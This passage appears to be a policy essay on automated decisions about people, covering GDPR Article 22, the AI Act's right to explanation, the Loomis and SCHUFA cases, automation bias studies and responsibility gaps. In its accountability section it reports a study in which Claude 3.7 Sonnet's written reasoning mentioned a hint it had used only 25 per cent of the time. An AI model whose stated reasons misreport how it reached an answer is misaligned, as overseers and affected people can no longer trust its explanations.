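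It is unclear whether she could ask today. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment and several other fields to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the new law postpones only particular obligations and keeps the general date of August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so it may already apply. An employer could still argue that the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet.

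The United Kingdom has moved towards allowing more automated decisions and relying on people to challenge them afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 of the GDPR, which let organisations fully automate significant decisions only under three narrow exceptions. They can now make such decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, although stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and offer much the same safeguards as EU law.

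### Whether the hearer must be human

British and EU law both provide for human intervention, but neither gives a reason why a machine couldn't hear a challenge if it understood the arguments and could change the result.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, collects the arguments for having a human decide. He calls problems such as bias, secrecy and inaccuracy "easy" because people can at least imagine a solution. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI could have the authority of human law even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He writes about judgments and statutes, but several of the arguments would also apply to decisions made by a hospital or an employer.

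Some of them concern deliberation. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), Frank Pasquale describes law as a system in which responsible people owe one another reasons. Avery illustrates the idea with a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. An AI system processes her statement, applies the rules flawlessly and returns the correct ruling. In Avery's account, someone was also supposed to listen to her, explain how her arguments counted, and take responsibility for the answer.

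Others concern the judge's own point of view. The legal scholar Joshua Davis argues that moral judgment requires someone who can endorse reasons as her own and accept blame for acting on them. On this view, a system that only manipulates symbols can state a reason but can't endorse it. This argument depends on disputed claims about the mind. Avery notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought consciousness might be an elaborate illusion, and that some AI systems might be conscious without anyone realising it.

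Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue, without relying on claims about consciousness, that in a democracy whoever passes judgment under the law should also be subject to it. A manager who dismisses someone for lateness could lose her own job for being late too, which gives her some reason to apply the rule as she would want it applied to her. An AI system has no job to lose, so this doesn't apply to it. The argument is appealing, but it only weakly supports relying on many human decision-makers, such as a judge who sentences people for stealing food but is unlikely ever to be hungry enough to steal it.

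In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person decide one's case. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate overall, protect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, make decisions better reasoned and more individual, or prevent wider harm to society. He concludes that none of these grounds justifies it. He would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, since the right would also cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

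The way human hearings often go supports Huq's position. A tired judge with sixty cases that morning may give the woman with the fine two minutes and a standard paragraph. The reasons a person gives also may not reveal how she decided. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and make mistakes, not because anyone expects them to describe their thoughts accurately. If reasons are valuable because other people can examine them, a machine's reasons could have much the same value.

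Eugene Volokh goes further in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes judging an AI judge by the quality of its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. Evaluators would compare its opinions with those of human judges without knowing who wrote which. Since hard legal questions have no established answers to check against, the test is whether the opinions persuade the evaluators. If the AI did at least as well as the average human judge, Volokh would see no reason to reject it for not being conscious.

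The woman could object that the test covers only the final document, and that her complaint is about what happened before it. Volokh could reasonably reply that litigants can't see into a human judge's mind either, so an opinion that deals carefully with each of their arguments is usually the best evidence they get that the judge listened.

Volokh and Huq seem right that much of a hearing doesn't need a human. A good enough system could understand what the woman says, answer it, and change the ruling if she is right. If she only wants to add a missing fact, she may even prefer a machine that never gets tired. But some person or institution must owe her an answer, because a system can't. That doesn't establish that the same person must also listen to her.

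The case for a human listener is stronger when someone asks for mercy. The employee may admit everything and ask her manager to let the matter pass. A company could program its system to excuse a first breach by anyone with seven years' service, which might save her job. But benefiting from a rule is different from being forgiven by a person. It is hard to say whether that difference matters enough to require a human, particularly since managers tend to forgive people they like.

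A right to a human hearing can also harm someone else. If a landlord and a tenant disagree about a deposit, and the AI judge is better than the human one, then giving the tenant a human judge on request imposes a worse judge on the landlord. The employee's request is easier to grant because she and the company are the only parties, and the company can spare an hour of a manager's time.

### How people rate human and AI judges

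Researchers have usually found that people prefer human judges to AI judges. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues report two experiments with a total of 1,822 participants. People recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complex.

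In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested what explains this preference. Participants in their two experiments read about legal proceedings and rated the fairness of each. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could interpret the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer when everything else was equal. But they rated an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

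The human judges' advantage came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether an AI would let people speak or understand them. If so, the advantage should shrink once people are convinced that a system is accurate. Public opinion may therefore be weaker support for a human hearer than it appears, because people may be worried mainly about mistakes.

Avery's own experiments, first published in 2025, point the other way. Participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. In one version the judges did all the work, in another they used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved. The ruling's text was the same in all three. Participants gave the AI-drafted opinion significantly less moral authority than the human one, and using AI only for research also lowered the opinion's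 authority somewhat. Parallel experiments on legislation had similar results.

Avery concludes that a ruling's authority in the public's eyes depends on more than its content. That is plausible, but his participants had no way of knowing whether the ruling was right. They may have taken delegation as a sign that the court hadn't been careful. An experiment could test this by telling all participants that independent lawyers had confirmed the ruling. Avery also acknowledges that such studies are few, mostly use surveys, and have modest samples.

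These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't show that an AI judge would wrong anybody. People might trust a judge more because of his accent, for example, but that wouldn't give him a better right to decide. The experiments are also a limited guide to whether people would obey a ruling, because someone who reads about an imaginary case may react differently from someone who has just lost a real one.

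Avery tries to connect perception with the nature of law by asking readers to imagine two identical apples, one that seems like food and one that doesn't seem edible or worth keeping. He suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that the second isn't an apple. But hearing that a robot picked an apple could make someone lose his appetite without giving him any reason to doubt that it is an apple.

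Perceptions matter to the argument from respect because whether an act is respectful depends partly on how people understand it. If almost everyone in a society regards a hearing before a machine as a brush-off, an employer who sends a dismissed worker to one is knowingly brushing her off. That could change as people get used to such hearings, just as a typed letter of condolence may once have seemed colder than it does now.

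Giving people the feeling of a fair hearing also carries a danger. The Houston opinion quotes the US Supreme Court's view that due process is partly meant to convey "a feeling that the government has dealt with him fairly". In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers chose the target, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke after it was final thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. A company could use the same effect by giving all dismissed employees a sympathetic meeting with a manager who has no power to reinstate them.

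## Accountability when a person signs what the system produced

A manager may sign a letter dismissing an employee without having the power to reinstate her. The signature suggests that a person made the decision and will answer for it, which may be untrue even if every fact in the letter is correct.

In 2010, a scandal broke out in the United States over robo-signing, in which mortgage lenders gave courts sworn statements signed by employees who had not checked the details of the loans. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, including statements of this kind. Lenders replied that the borrowers were behind on their payments. Even if that was true of every borrower, the courts had asked for someone who knew the facts and could answer questions about them, and the lenders had not provided such a person.

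### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. For decisions about people, accountability therefore requires an identifiable party who must give reasons and can face consequences.

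A company can easily record which version of an AI model produced a report about an employee, and when. That record shows her where the report came from, but the model can't be accountable to her for it.

A system can also write out reasons, though these may not match how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, and people misreport their reasons too. A more lasting problem arises if the hospital never had a reason for ranking patients by survival. The system can explain why it gave a patient a 50 per cent chance of survival, but it can't supply the hospital's missing reason.

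Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an AI system. A company can retrain it or switch it off, but it has no savings, licence or career to lose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. Such a robot could pay compensation only from money somebody had set aside for it, so people would still bear the cost.

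The organisation that deploys a system therefore has to supply what the system lacks by naming someone with the power to change how it uses the system, giving its own reasons for the decision, and putting its own money or somebody's position at risk. Different people can do these things, as when an airline pays for what its chatbot told a customer. The employee may accept that the report about her is true and still ask why she didn't get a warning, which the organisation can't explain if nobody chose between a warning and dismissal.

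### A risk score at sentencing

Many organisations try to preserve accountability by treating the output as advice and letting a person decide. A Wisconsin court tested this remedy in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from the COMPAS risk tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

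In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when setting the conditions of probation, for example, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

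Some of the court's reasons would disappear if the tool improved. For instance, nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. But the court also pointed out that sentences serve purposes besides preventing reoffending. Even an accurate forecast of reoffending doesn't measure how much punishment an offender deserves for his crime.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support it. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court didn't have to decide whether a court could violate equal protection by applying an accurate generalisation about men to one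 man.

The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on this statement to find that the score had not been determinative. But if a score is acceptable because it changed nothing, it is hard to see why the judge needed it. Such a claim is also hard for anyone to check, perhaps even the judge who makes it.

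Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. However, any factor with some weight will change the outcome in some close cases. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicted that a high score would still make the minimum sentence much less likely.

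The duty to give independent reasons is still worth having, because a judge has to defend the sentence by referring to the defendant and his crime, and an appeal court can examine what she wrote. Justice Shirley Abrahamson also wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She admitted that her own court had understood the tool poorly. The lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions about it, and the court had refused a brief from the company that made it.

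### When a score counts as the decision

European law also distinguishes between informing a decision and making one. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid it by having a person take the final step.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on one such arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

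In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a determining role in whether a loan is granted, even though a different company sends the refusal. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had produced it.

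The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. The company must qualify for one of the exceptions before it starts making solely automated decisions; having a person review files only after customers object is not enough.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of how banks were found to use it in practice. The same score could be mere information if banks often lent to people with low scores. Accuracy therefore does not exempt a score from the prohibition in Article 22 and can even bring it within the prohibition, because the better a score predicts, the more reason a bank has to follow it.

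The judgment dealt with a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear about a company that runs its own system and has a manager sign the results. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines partly cover this case. They say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But if a lender's staff agree with 98 per cent of the scores, that figure doesn't show whether they studied the files before approving the scores. A regulator would have to look at how the staff work, including how long they spend on each file.

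Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

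### Whether reviewers really review

Under both Loomis and SCHUFA, a great deal depends on what the person who receives the system's output does with it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had found that the treatments didn't match the diagnoses on a list. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay doctors faster. Even if every mismatch was real, a doctor can't consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds.

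Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because an agency can point to the official who supervises it.

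Automation bias is the tendency to approve whatever a system recommends. Researchers who study it usually give people some wrong outputs, because a reviewer who approves a correct output may have checked it or may simply have trusted it. The results are also relevant to accurate systems, since they show how often reviewers check an output before signing it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

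Training may not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received advice without such errors. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had more training than most managers who approve AI reports will get.

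How an organisation sets up the review can make matters worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying them for good performance had no consistent effect. A company should expect few cancelled dismissals if managers must write a page of reasons to cancel one but nothing to approve one.

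An experiment on hiring is closer to cases in which the output leaves a real choice open. Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview from white and non-white applicants who were equally qualified, so participants were free to choose either group. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose the groups at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to about 90 per cent of cases. A manager who receives a true report together with a recommendation to dismiss may likewise be less free to give a warning.

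But reviewers don't always defer to the system. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in some bail cases and not in others. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse results. Human review was worth having there, but mainly because the algorithm wasn't very good.

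### The reviewer's dilemma

A reviewer who always follows a very accurate system contributes only a signature, and one who often overrules it may do harm. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes, which is better than many people in the experiments managed, but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs. She fixes 30 errors and introduces about 48, so the results would be more accurate if she signed everything without reading it.

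The person who signs has less room for error as the system improves. If the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and she corrects 30 of them, she does more good than harm as long as she overturns fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct outputs (30 out of 950). If it makes only ten mistakes and she corrects the same share, six, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent (6 out of 990), and if it makes none, any output she overturns becomes a mistake.

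People who review an algorithm's recommendations often make decisions worse by overriding them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm, and found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it. The remaining 10 per cent did better, so an organisation could let only its best reviewers override, at least until the system overtook them too. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

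The dilemma arises only when the reviewer answers the same question as the system. A doctor who second-guesses survival estimates therefore faces it. The manager in the dismissal case can avoid it because she can believe the report and still choose a warning. Her choice would not be an error under any measure of the system's accuracy.

The hiring experiment suggests that this freedom is easily lost, but an employer can protect it. It could send managers the finding without a recommended penalty, or have them write down their own choice before they see a recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. People liked them less, which may be why few companies use them.

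### Blame without control

If the person who signs didn't really decide, it may be unclear who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that nobody meets this condition for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because the manufacturer can't predict what they will do and the operator can't control it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

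This gap arises mostly when something unforeseen happens, which is less common when an output is accurate and used as intended. If a hospital ranks patients by a well-tested estimate of survival and the patient with the lower estimate dies without a bed, the outcome was foreseeable because the hospital chose a rule under which some patients would not get one. The hospital can answer for that choice without knowing how the model calculated each estimate, so greater accuracy leaves the institution using the system with less of an excuse.

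Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias feared. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible can adapt to new technology. John Danaher accepts that there are gaps but thinks some are welcome. Choosing between two patients leaves a moral burden whichever way the choice goes, and he argues that it can be reasonable to let a machine relieve people of it. This is attractive for the doctor on duty but much less so for the health authority, because the family of the patient who died still deserves to hear the reasons for the rule.

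The opposite danger is that someone gets the blame without having had any control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

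The system failed in that crash, but an operator can also take the blame for a correct output. The manager with two hundred dismissal notices to read in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If a newspaper finds that the manager dismissed a woman who was late because her father was dying, the company can truthfully say that a manager approved the decision.

A fair reply to Elish is that we can blame the institution without excusing the person who signed. The safety driver had accepted a job that consisted of watching the road, and a doctor who signs refusals without reading them shares responsibility with her employer. But how much blame the person deserves should depend on whether they had the time, the information and the power to say no. The manager with 18 seconds had the power, but not the time or the information.

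### Moving the review elsewhere

One way out of the dilemma is to review the rule instead of each case. Green proposes something similar. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and that people can carry out any oversight it plans, and the public would then have to approve those reasons. The reviewers could also sample decisions to find patterns that aren't visible in any single file, such as a rule that mostly catches parents of young children.

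British banking rules show how to make one person responsible for that kind of review. Since 2016, banks have had to make a named senior manager responsible for each main part of the business. Regulators can fine her personally if something goes wrong and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Nobody expects her to read every loan file. A similar duty would suit whoever sets the rule that a confirmed breach leads to dismissal. The weakness is that reviewing the rule won't reveal that one employee had stopped to help at a car crash.

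Reviewing only contested cases deals with that problem, and it reserves human time for cases where someone has said there is something to consider. It also eases the dilemma, because a person who accepts an accurate output will usually contest something the output left open. But many people never contest anything. The health research organisation KFF found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44 per cent of the appealed refusals. Those who stay silent may be ill, frightened or unaware that they can object. An employer could reduce the problem by asking every employee for their side before it acts, and by having someone examine a random sample of the cases in which nobody replied.

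Under strict liability, the institution pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. This would remove the need to find a culprit and stop a company from avoiding responsibility by blaming the person who signed. Strict liability is an excellent remedy for errors but much less useful for accurate outputs, because it first requires a legal definition of the harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market from December 2026, require a defect, and a system that correctly reports a breach has none.

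Making a hospital compensate every patient who didn't get a bed would give it no reason to choose well, because it would have to pay someone whichever patient it chose. The payment would work like insurance. Liability works better when it depends on how the institution decided, as with Italy's rule that a dismissal based solely on automated processing is void. But a company can treat compensation as a running cost and never explain itself, so payment can't replace the duty to give reasons.

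If a company's rule makes dismissal automatic after a confirmed breach, the dismissal letter could name the director who approved the rule, so the employee would know whom to ask why it doesn't allow a warning. The letter would name the branch manager only if the manager had been free to choose a warning and had time to consider one.
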